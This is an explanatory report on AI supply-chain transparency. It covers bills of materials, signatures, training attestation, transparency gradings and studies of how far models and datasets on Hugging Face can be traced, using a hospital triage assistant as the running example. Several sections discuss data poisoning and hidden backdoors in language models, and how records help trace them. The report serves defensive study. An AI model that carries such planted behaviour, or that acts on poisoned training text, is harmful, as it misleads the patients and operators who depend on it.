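SPDX 3.0 divides its fields into groups called profiles. According to SPDX's documentation, the AI profile covers things such as a model's limitations, training methods and energy use, and the Dataset profile covers a dataset's type, size, collection method and preparation. A draft of the specification, OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, makes only the Core and Software profiles mandatory, so an inventory can leave out the AI and Dataset profiles and still be valid SPDX.

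SPDX is also good at describing how things relate. Bennet (2026) says in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the next version raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. That should make it easier to distinguish, for example, a model trained on a dataset from one only tested on it. SPDX (2026) released this version for testing in January and warned that some features could still change.

The formats now have fields for most of what the hospital would want to know, so the main obstacle is finding someone able and willing to fill them in.

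### An inventory for the triage assistant

A shortened inventory for the hospital's assistant might look like this. The entries are hypothetical.

| Field | Entry | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| System name, version and producer | Triage assistant 2.1, from the vendor | The vendor |
| Software components | 212 packages, including LiteLLM, each with its version and hash | The vendor, with an automatic tool |
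| Fine-tuned model: hash | Fingerprint of the vendor's weights file | The vendor |
| Fine-tuning data: origin | 60,000 notes from three clinics, labelled by nurses | The vendor |
| Base model: name, version and hash | Details of the file that the vendor downloaded | The vendor |
| Base model: lineage | Trained partly on answers from a named version of the closed model | Only the base-model developer |
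| Pretraining data: origin | Which Common Crawl archives the developer used and how it filtered them | Only the base-model developer |
| Pretraining data: hash | Fingerprint of the final corpus | Only the base-model developer, if it kept the corpus |
| Closed model: training data | Sources and filters | Only the closed model's owner |
| Known vulnerabilities | Links to published reports | The vendor, for flaws that someone has reported |
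| Undiscovered backdoors and inherited traits | Blank | Nobody |

The hospital most wants to know what is in the last row, which is not a G7 field. A software inventory with no known vulnerabilities is moderately reassuring, because many people look for flaws in popular packages and publish what they find. But when a model has had little testing, the absence of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

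The vendor can truthfully write "unknown" in the rows about pretraining and lineage, but the base-model developer can't, since it chose the data and sent the prompts to the closed model. Under CISA's rule, the developer would have to answer or state that it was withholding the information. The closed model's terms may give the developer a motive to withhold the lineage, but the vendor would at least know what to ask about if it saw an entry marked "withheld". The hospital could write the rule into its contract with the vendor, and the vendor could prefer base models whose developers follow it.

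### How complete generated inventories are

Few model developers write inventories by hand, so researchers have built tools that generate them from a model's public page. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each.

| Information | Share of inventories that include it |
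|---|---|
| Model name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

OWASP's tool also gives each inventory a completeness score out of 100. The average was 54.31, with scores ranging from 46.6 to 68.7. These scores overstate how complete the inventories are, because 20 of the points are for fields the tool fills in itself, such as the name of the format. On average, the inventories earned only 19.51% of the points available for the model card.

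The zero for intended use is hard to believe, since plenty of developers say what their models are for. In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) built a different generator and tested it on 312 models, finding intended uses for 24.68% and descriptions for 42.95%. Their sample contained only models with at least 100 likes and at least 100 downloads, so better documentation probably explains some of the difference. But it can't plausibly account for a count of zero among 97,940 models, and the OWASP tool probably failed to pick up the information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected which fields appeared. Their lowest figures are therefore better evidence of the generator's limits than of what developers disclose.

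D'Avino and colleagues looked into why their tool left some fields empty. It should have filled 12 fields for each model, but 39.26% of the entries were missing. They read the model cards by hand and found that in 77.62% of these cases the card did not contain the information. In another 21.56%, the information was in a section that the tool did not associate with the field. The remaining 0.82% were on pages that required visitors to accept conditions first.

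*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) combines the first two causes, developers' omissions and the tool's mistakes, into a single figure of 99.18%. That figure is correct, but the balance between the two causes varies a lot by field. The model card contained a description in 68.54% of the cases where the inventory lacked one, but it omitted datasets in 86.61% of the cases where the inventory lacked them. A better tool would therefore recover many descriptions but few datasets.

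Part of the trouble is that developers organise their model cards as they like. Hugging Face offers a template, but among the 10,000 most downloaded models, D'Avino and colleagues found only 1,118 cards with the template's "Training Data" heading. Ordinary software packages are much easier to inventory because they come with names and versions in a standard form. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested three tools for making software inventories, all of which filled in the basic fields at least 99.7% of the time. But under a strict reading, one tool always named the inventory's author and the other two never did.

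Information missing from a model card may still be public. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the OWASP tool reported that energy use was missing for OLMo 2, an open model. The tool had found the link to the model's technical paper but did not read the paper, which states that pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version used 131 megawatt-hours. Xu and colleagues then examined 26 models that can write code, using a language model to rate how much evidence the developers had published on 20 subjects, from consent and licensing to wages and emissions. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the model cards alone and 2.82 with the linked sources included.

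Reading the linked documents along with the model cards also changed comparisons between old and new releases. Based on model cards alone, newer releases had 14 large declines in disclosure and seven large improvements. With the linked documents included, there were seven declines and 16 improvements. Some developers had apparently moved information from the card to a report.

These were official releases from ten publishers, so they probably have better papers than most models on Hugging Face. Even after following the links, between 58% and 85% of the models had no evidence on subjects such as wages and working conditions. Following links can also introduce errors, because a paper may describe a different version of the model. The triage vendor should therefore read the base model's technical report before writing "unknown", and check that the report covers the version it downloaded.

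### What a signature proves

Most AI bills of materials repeat what developers wrote about themselves. Signatures can make these statements and the model files they refer to harder to alter.

To sign a model, the developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the developer's public key. The check fails if even one weight has changed, so a valid signature proves that the files are the ones the key's owner signed. A hash alone gives weaker protection, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash printed next to it.

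A signature does not prove that the file was sound when the developer signed it. A developer that unknowingly trained on 250 planted documents could sign the resulting model, and every check would succeed. A signed pickle file that contains malicious code would also pass.

A signature check also depends on who holds the key. The attackers who hijacked a LiteLLM maintainer's account could have produced valid signatures if they had also obtained the project's signing key. Someone who takes over an abandoned username on Hugging Face could sign a malicious model with a new key, so the vendor's software must check whose key it is, not just that a signature exists. A signature can also fail to match when nobody has done anything wrong, because a third party that compresses a signed model changes the file.

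A signed inventory has the same limits. CISA says the author's signature assures the recipient that the inventory is as the author created it, and treats accuracy and completeness as separate matters. A false inventory can therefore carry a valid signature. The signature does make it harder for the author to later deny having made the false statement, which could matter to the hospital in a dispute.

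### Recording the training as it happens

An inventory would be more trustworthy if someone other than the developer had watched the training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which the platform that trains the model also writes the inventory.

A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data). The platform runs the training in an isolated container, records the software environment, and hashes the inputs and the finished model. It puts these hashes into a signed attestation, then produces a signed inventory in CycloneDX format. Anyone can later submit the inventory or one of the files to check whether it matches the record. The developer can't run its own code during training, because that code could falsify the record.

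Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to the recorded files. In their tests, producing the inventory took about 0.35 to 0.39 seconds however long the training ran. This added 3% to a five-epoch run of 13 seconds and less than 0.2% to a 100-epoch run of 231 seconds.

These were tiny training runs on a single consumer graphics card. For a large model, the time needed to build the inventory would depend more on the size of the files than on the number of epochs, because the platform hashes each file once, however many times the model trains on it. At one gigabyte per second, hashing the 21.6 terabytes of training data that the K2 Team released would take six hours. That is very little compared with pretraining a large language model, so the overhead would probably still be small.

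The restriction on code is a much bigger obstacle, because the prototype handles only classification and regression on images and tables, using the TensorFlow library, and leading developers are unlikely to give up their own training code. Users also have to trust the platform's operator, which holds the only signing key. Some other projects use special hardware to produce evidence about the training run without a trusted operator.

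Even if the triage vendor could fine-tune its model on such a platform, the record would begin with the base model the vendor uploaded. The hospital could confirm which base model and which notes were used for fine-tuning, but would learn nothing about the base model's pretraining. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest linking inventories into a full chain as future work. This would require the base-model developer to have used a similar system.

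The platform checks a dataset's structure but not its content, so poisoned data in the correct format would pass. The record could still help after someone discovered the poisoning, because its hash would identify every model trained on exactly that file. If a developer had merged the poisoned file with other data before training, the hash would be different and the search would miss the model.

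## What developers have published, and how it has been graded

Two groups of researchers have graded what developers publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, based at Stanford, compares companies on subjects ranging from training data to user feedback. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the training data summaries that EU law requires.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

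The index awards one point for each of 100 "indicators", which are yes-or-no questions about a company's main model. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on every indicator. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two team members scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

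Developers earn no points for vague disclosures. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scored zero for its account of how it acquired the data for its o3 model. OpenAI had said the data included information from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers. However, if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly, the CRFM team generally awards the point.

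Twelve indicators cover data acquisition, including the largest sources of public, licensed, user and synthetic data. Five more cover data properties, such as the amount of data, its languages and whether outsiders can examine it.

| Company | Total out of 100 | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% |
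| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 41 | 31% | 15% |

Data processing has only three indicators, and Wan and colleagues give no average for it. IBM earned all three points, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

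AI21 Labs explained almost everything about how it acquired its data but nothing about how much there was or what it covered. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only company to let outsiders such as auditors see its training data, and the only one to describe the data well enough for others to recreate it. The Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the team says did not affect the scores.

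Companies disclosed more about parent models than about data. Seven of the 13 named the models theirs depended on, and the indicator covers teacher models used for distillation. These disclosures can help people trace inherited behaviour.

The scores contain some errors. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, the team also had an AI agent search for information. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found for eight. The team added the agent's findings, but nobody ran the same check on the other seven companies. The figures for training data are probably more reliable than the totals, because the agent rarely found anything new about what went into a model.

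### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The changes that Wan and colleagues report imply that the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that left had averaged over 60.

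Changes to the indicators explain some of the remaining fall. The team kept only nine unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. It also raised the standard for several. A company could once earn a point by clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

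Reports compiled by the team score about half as much as those companies write themselves. On 59% of the indicators about what went into the model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025.

Even so, some companies withdrew information. AI21 Labs reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and its score fell by 29 points, while Mistral's fell by 37. The other seven returning companies gained about two points on average, so the evidence for a general decline is weak. Companies' growing reluctance to take part is better evidence of one. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which appears to be the latest edition, reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared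 with 30% in 2025.

### EU summaries arrive late

In August 2025, the EU began requiring developers to publish a summary of their models' training data, but for months hardly any did. That December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models with no more than a short passage about training data. After what they call an exhaustive search, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, could assess only five summaries published by 12 January. In March, the same researchers wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none, and presumed that the companies were taking advantage of the year before the AI Office could enforce the rule.

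Companies published far more summaries around the time enforcement began. In early August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 published summaries and 20 missing ones. By December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that it judged to need a summary but found none for. The number of summaries had doubled, but the share of models without one had risen from 34% to 37%. Enforcement probably prompted many companies to publish, but they were also releasing new models without summaries.

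The figure of 46 is a preliminary judgement and could be too high or too low. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that Sol might not need its own if it derives from Luna without significant differences. Google accounts for 14 of the 46, and some of its documents cover whole families of models. But the lab's December lists include no models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI, so it may also have missed models that need a summary.

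IBM and Writer are both among the index's top three companies, but the lab found no summary for four of IBM's Granite models or for two models from Writer. IBM answered every question about training data that the Stanford team asked, so it evidently had the information. A buyer who consulted only one of the two gradings could get the wrong impression of IBM.

Training-data summaries are hard to find partly because there is no official register and companies publish them wherever they like. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, describes having to extract one from the source code of an interactive web page. It was the summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, one of the better ones, so a summary can be hard to find even when the company isn't trying to hide anything.

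### How the lab reaches a grade

The lab gives each summary two grades. Transparency is about whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness is about whether the intended readers can find and understand it. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets out 242 questions, each with a weight from 1 to 25 that reflects how much the lab thinks it matters. If $w_i$ is the weight of question $i$ and $s_i$ is the mark for it, from 0 to 1, the score on either scale is

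$$100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} .$$

A score of 95 or more earns an A+, 80 earns a B+, 60 a C+, 50 a C and 40 a D+. Anything below 25 is an F.

Because of the weights, some omissions lower a score sharply. If a developer crawled the web itself and adds no optional comments, the section on crawled pages is worth up to 83 points for usefulness. Fifty of those depend on an accessible and readable list of the main domains, so a developer without one can score at most 33, or just under 40%. AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* lists summaries from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Mistral that score 39 on that section.

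The lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by December. Ten earned at least a B+ for both transparency and usefulness, including summaries from the French company Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face. None of the ten came from the largest laboratories. OpenAI's language models mostly got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's got a C and a D+. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Adobe and NVIDIA did better than most large companies and DeepSeek did worse.

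Poor grades have not obviously changed the largest companies' disclosure practices. For example, OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 66 for transparency and 47 for usefulness.

### Apertus and GPT-6 Astra

The Swiss AI Initiative's open model Apertus earned an A and an A+. Its scores differ most from GPT-6 Astra's in the sections about where the data came from. Each cell below gives the transparency score, then the usefulness score.

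| Part of the summary | Apertus | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 100 / 100 | 46 / 7 |
| Private datasets | 100 / not applicable | 34 / 100 |
| Crawled pages | 100 / not applicable | 73 / 24 |
| User data | 100 / not applicable | 74 / 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 100 / not applicable | 89 / 70 |
| Data processing | 100 / 100 | 90 / 57 |
| Overall | 90 / 97 | 66 / 47 |

The comparison is partly unfair to OpenAI. Maynard notes that Apertus's developers ticked "no" for commercial licences, their own crawling and user data, so they had much less to explain. They also had fewer business secrets to protect. But the gap is widest on public datasets, which both developers used. The lab gives full marks on those questions only if the developer provides a link and a specific version for every large dataset and clearly explains how it selected any part of it.

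OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers large public datasets in a single sentence that names Common Crawl. OpenAI doesn't provide a link, specify the version or explain which pages it chose. Common Crawl releases its archives in dated versions, so omitting the version would make it harder to investigate poisoned pages.

The EU form also requires developers to list the main domain names they crawled. OpenAI instead lists types of sites, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". For private datasets from third parties, it says only that the data came from a diverse set of domains and contexts. It says its measures for removing illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, so readers can't tell which it used on this model.

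In its summary, OpenAI does name its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block it in future, and says that it trained on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex. It also says that GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 generated some of the synthetic data. Testers could therefore check GPT-6 Astra for traits inherited from those three models, but not from the "specialized internal and third-party models" that also contributed, because OpenAI does not name them.

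Other companies' summaries have similar gaps. In August the AI Accountability Lab complained that most developers named Common Crawl without specifying a version, and that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

### What the size bands hide

OpenAI ticked the top band for every type of training data in GPT-6 Astra, which for text means more than 10 trillion tokens. Maynard found SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters, in the same band as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5. The K2 Team's largest model, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, would also fall in that band. Maynard points out that the form puts 12 trillion tokens and 50 trillion in the same band.

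That difference in corpus size matters for any risk that depends on what share of the text an attacker has planted, though apparently much less for backdoors. To match the share of false articles in the medical poisoning experiment, an attacker would need to plant about 240,000 in the smaller corpus and a million in the larger one.

The form can still distinguish models trained on images and sound from those trained only on text. It also shows which companies train on their users' data, an entry Maynard considers one of the more informative.

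### OpenAI's Californian summary

California has no official form for these disclosures, and OpenAI's California disclosure seems less specific than its European one. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes it as a list of general sources: the public internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. Orr adds that OpenAI does not explicitly tell copyright holders whether it used their work or say whether it captured private information, though the statute lists both topics.

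This is close to the answer about o3 that earned zero on the index. In Europe, the same company named a public dataset, a crawler and three parent models. The two documents may not cover the same models, but the contrast suggests that a company discloses more when it has specific fields to fill in than when it has only a general duty, even if it fills in some of them badly.

### Why developers say so little

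Companies have given several reasons for withholding information. Google said in its report for the index that disclosing its training data and how it acquired that data could help someone poison the data. The text for Anthropic cites the need "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property" for 27 of the 100 indicators.

Google's argument has some merit. An attacker who knows a model's sources can't poison that model once training has finished, but could target the next one. A full list of domains might reveal a small, neglected site that is cheap to take over. However, this risk is a poor reason to withhold the version of Common Crawl, because attackers already know that developers use Common Crawl, and the old archives no longer change.

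Open Future doubts that complete summaries would reveal meaningful secrets, because it thinks all the large developers train on much the same public data. It suspects the developers would rather not make this obvious. If Open Future is right, neither rivals nor the hospital would learn much from comparing the developers' domain lists. Outsiders can't test this while the companies withhold the lists.

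Orr objects that even complete lists would leave out why each item was included. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose which pages their crawlers collect first. Orr cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. If so, the triage assistant may have learned more from medical associations than from patients describing their symptoms in their own words. Orr also argues that documentation written afterwards turns improvised choices into a tidy story, which hides that they could have been made differently.

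This is a good argument about whose language and interests a dataset represents. It matters less for tampering or inherited traits, where an investigator needs to know which sources and parent models the developer used, regardless of why. Reasons are also harder to check than a dataset's contents, and a company can easily write flattering ones afterwards. For safety, the most valuable reasons would be specific, such as why a developer set a filter for dangerous biology at a particular strength and what it lost as a result. The index already covers the purpose of each processing method and of the main sources of synthetic data.

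### Good grades and true statements

Both gradings measure whether information is present and how detailed it is. The AI Accountability Lab has a correctness category, but for now it assumes that a developer's statements are correct unless the summary contradicts itself. A developer that ticked "no" for user data but had trained on millions of private messages could get full marks for that section. Detecting the false answer would take technical tests or access to the data.

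Some entries look odd even without such tests. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's crawled data was collected from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, but OpenAI only launched in December 2015. It may have counted older pages crawled by someone else, but it does not explain the 2013 date. The section still scored 73 for transparency.

Even the usefulness scale can give a high score to an answer that nobody could use. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 for usefulness on private datasets, although OpenAI named none of them. On this item, the grading lab mainly considers whether a non-expert could understand the description, so a vague one can score well.

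The weights also reflect the law's purposes, which mostly concern rights. Each question about the list of domains is worth 25 points, because copyright owners need that list. Each question about crawl dates is worth seven, although an investigator of poisoned data would need them just as much. The index, by contrast, gives every indicator the same weight, so disclosing a parent model earns a company no more points than publishing its terms of use.

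Neither scheme involves searching the data, so no grade is evidence that a model is safe, and a model with an A+ could still have a backdoor. Microsoft's Phi-4 has the worst grades in the lab's table, a D and an F, but may have been trained on clean data. The section scores are more useful to the triage vendor than the overall grade. To find out which base models it could trace after a poisoning incident, the vendor should check the scores for public datasets and crawled pages, then read those entries to see whether they include versions and dates.

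## Studies of how far datasets and models can be traced

The gradings mostly concern well-known developers. Hugging Face also hosts models from hobbyists, students and small firms, and its records are public, so researchers can count how often an outsider could trace a model or dataset to its origins. Tracing sometimes fails because nobody recorded a fact that somebody knew, which better practice can fix. In other cases the information no longer exists, such as the text of a deleted web page that nobody copied.

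### Licences and sources of datasets

Researchers have studied licences more than any other kind of record, partly because software can read them. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. Annotators looked for any licence that the creators had given to the data itself, then compared it with the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

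The three sites listed no licence for 69 to 72% of the datasets. After annotators searched by hand, about 30% still had none. On Hugging Face, they found a licence for 894 of the 1,289 datasets that lacked one on the site, so most of these datasets did have a licence that a patient search could find.

The audit also reports that the sites labelled 16 to 29% of datasets too permissively. That sounds worse than it is, because the count treats a missing licence as more permissive than a restrictive one. Hugging Face accounts for 505 of these cases, and in 217 of them it simply listed no licence. The more serious errors are 122 datasets that Hugging Face listed as free for commercial use although their creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic use. That is 28% of all the datasets with such limits. People who uploaded datasets had often mistaken the licence on the accompanying code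 for a licence on the data. (The audit counts OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which is disputable for anyone who didn't generate the data themselves.)

Finding out where the text came from took more work. Volunteers read about 500 papers to identify the original sources, and for 7% of datasets they found only that the text came from unspecified web pages. Mahari and colleagues attribute the difficulty to repackaging, in which someone combines several datasets into a collection, someone else builds a larger collection from that one, and each cites only the sources they used directly. One collection in the audit contained 450 datasets. This gap is also due to missing records, since each compiler could have passed on the list of sources.

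### Web pages that change after collection

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same initiative, examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied the public training corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The researchers collected monthly copies of each site's terms of service and its robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. The copies came from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and ran from January 2016 to April 2024.

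In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three corpora came from sites that completely blocked at least one of the AI-related crawlers in the study. By April 2024, that share had grown to 5 to 7%. Among the largest sources, it had grown from under 3% to between 20 and 33%.

These changes came after the crawls. C4 dates from April 2019, so a buyer who checks a site's rules today learns very little about what the site allowed then. Longpre and colleagues also decline to treat the earlier lack of restrictions as consent, which is sensible because few site owners in 2019 were thinking about language models.

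A developer can keep its web data traceable by storing each page with its address, the date and the site's rules at the time. If it stores only the address, the page may later disappear, as some of the images on LAION's list had. The Wayback Machine can fill some gaps, but Longpre and colleagues had to leave out the domains it lacked. The stored copy matters most after an attack, because someone could plant text just before a crawl and delete it a day later, and the live page would no longer show it.

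### Filtering that discards source labels

Web text can still be traced to its sources after filtering. C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma were all heavily filtered, yet Longpre and colleagues could rank the domains by how much text each had supplied. Keeping the source addresses also takes little storage, since a 100-character address adds about 3% to a page of 3,000 characters. A developer that drops the addresses when it mixes its sources together loses the record of where the text came from and saves almost no space.

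Removing duplicates can also make a text's origin harder to trace. Suppose the same paragraph about chest pain appears on 40 websites and the filter keeps one copy. A good log would list all 40 addresses. Without the log, the label on the remaining copy may point to a harmless site when the paragraph came from a hacked one. Even a full log can't show who wrote the paragraph if all 40 sites had it before the crawler arrived. Other archives may show this, but if they don't, the author can't be identified.

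Training then discards whatever labels remain, so the developer's own records are the only direct link between a page and the finished model.

### Synthetic data

When a model generates training text, dataset creators can easily record the model's name and version, the instructions it was given and the date. Many creators were already using such text in 2023. Mahari and colleagues found that 45.5% of datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use were synthetic, compared with about 13% of other datasets. Most of the synthetic datasets came from commercial models, mainly OpenAI's.

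An investigator can use the record to trace the chain back to the parent model, but not to the parent's own sources. If the closed model in the hospital's chain wrote that a certain headache can wait until morning, it may have combined that advice from thousands of pages, none of which contained it in full. Even if the model's owner published the whole corpus, an investigator could only estimate which pages mattered. Some information about the origin of the advice is therefore lost, however careful everyone was.

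Unlabelled AI text on the web is even harder to trace. The crawler collects it along with everything else, and the developer never learns that another model wrote it. The website's owner might know and be able to supply the missing record, but once the owner forgets or the site closes, nobody can.

### Undeclared parents

*An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) examines documentation on Hugging Face, covering 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from July 2024. Only 15.4% of models had a declared base model and 9.9% a declared training dataset, although nearly every model must have been trained on at least one dataset. In a graph linking each declared base model to the models built on it, 83.5% of models had no connection to any other.

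Some of the 83.5% of models that declare no parent were built from scratch, and many uploads look like coursework (over 5,600 models share a name taken from an exercise about landing a spacecraft). Nobody knows how many of the 83.5% had a parent to declare, so the figure does not measure how many parents are hidden.

Declarations also contained a lot of errors.

| What the developer entered | Cases |
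|---|---|
| A dataset name that matched nothing on Hugging Face | 34,159 |
| A base model's name without its owner | 16,477 |
| A base model's name that matched nothing | 2,501 |
| A model in the field for datasets | 1,416 |
| The model itself as its own base model | 675 |

A model's name can be ambiguous without its owner's name. "roberta-base" probably refers to the popular model from Facebook, but 39 other models had the same name, so Stalnaker and colleagues had to assume that developers meant the most popular one. They also found 596 models whose names had changed since someone cited them. Hugging Face gives every model a permanent identifier, but they saw no developer use it to refer to a parent model.

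When a model's parent is undeclared, the developer could nearly always have recorded it, since they had to obtain the parent's weights to build on them. A permanent identifier and a hash would be enough to identify the parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out that methods which reconstruct family trees from declared links can't place models that have none, so an outsider has to examine those models' weights or outputs.

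Documentation does not seem to be catching up with the number of models. According to *When Models Meet Users* (2026), an earlier study of 159,000 models found that 14% disclosed their training datasets. Stalnaker and colleagues found 9.9%, and *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 7.1%. The methods may differ, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

### Family trees and merged models

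When developers do declare which models theirs were derived from, the resulting family trees can be large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face using the tags that link a model to its parent. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 descendants over five generations.

Derived models had thinner documentation than their parents. On average, a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text. To learn much about a great-grandchild model, a vendor would therefore have to read its ancestors' cards, which requires each developer in the line to have named the parent model. If each developer did so 80% of the time, independently of the others, the vendor could trace the model back to its root only about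 half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

Merged models don't fit into a tree at all, because they have more than one parent. Laufer and colleagues left them out of their comparison of relatives for this reason. In the simplest kind of merge, a developer takes a weighted average of two models with the same architecture:

$$w = a\,w_1 + (1-a)\,w_2 .$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the parents' weights and $a$ is the share given to the first parent. Whoever merges the models can easily list the parents and the value of $a$, so this information is at first missing only because it was not recorded. An outsider who has the merged weights $w$, one parent and $a$ can calculate the other parent exactly, as $w_2 = (w - a\,w_1)/(1-a)$. Without either parent, the original pair cannot be recovered from the merged weights, because infinitely many pairs would give the same result.

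Even with full records, a tester who checks both parents could miss a fault that comes from combining them.

### Reposted copies

Many models on Hugging Face are compressed copies of other people's models. The Granite model had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them compressed copies. Other models on the site are plain copies under a new owner's name. In their ES-Trace study, Xu and colleagues found so many third-party copies among the most downloaded coding models that the list was a poor guide to the official releases.

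A hash or signature from the original developer makes it possible to trace an exact copy back to that developer, no matter who reposted the file. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* proposes that publishers sign their models with Sigstore, a system that open-source software projects already use.

A compressed copy of a model no longer matches the original file, so tracing it requires a record of the original and the compression settings. With both, someone could often repeat the compression and compare the results. But compression rounds off the weights, so if every copy of the original is lost, nobody can rebuild it from the compressed version.

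### Licences lost between dataset, model and application

Licences also show how well information is passed along the whole supply chain, because many of them require the next developer to pass on their terms. If developers fail to pass on even those terms, they are unlikely to be more reliable with voluntary notes about data quality.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, linked datasets and models to the programs that use them. They searched GitHub for the names of 9,112 popular models, then analysed the code to confirm that each program ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 software repositories. The share of links with a licence conflict varied greatly with the rules the team applied.

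| Rules for what counts as a conflict | Dataset to model | Model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues' own | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| The European Commission's | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| An earlier study's | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The 35.5% figure comes mostly from one rule. Jewitt and colleagues count a conflict when a program replaces an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's, with a permissive one that lets people do almost anything. Such replacements account for 84.9% of the conflicts between models and applications, and the older sets of rules don't cover AI-specific licences properly. The team calculates that choosing a different licence would fix 86.4% of these conflicts.

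The team's 2026 study followed 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Permissive licences reached the application 95.1% of the time, but every category that imposes real obligations did so less than 7% of the time. For example, share-alike licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains.

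The contrast is probably weaker evidence about permissive licences than it seems. In the 2025 study, about 91% of the licences found in software repositories were permissive, so developers who ignored upstream licences entirely would produce almost the same pattern. Developers do not reliably follow even the permissive terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 3.2% of models with a permissive label include both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications.

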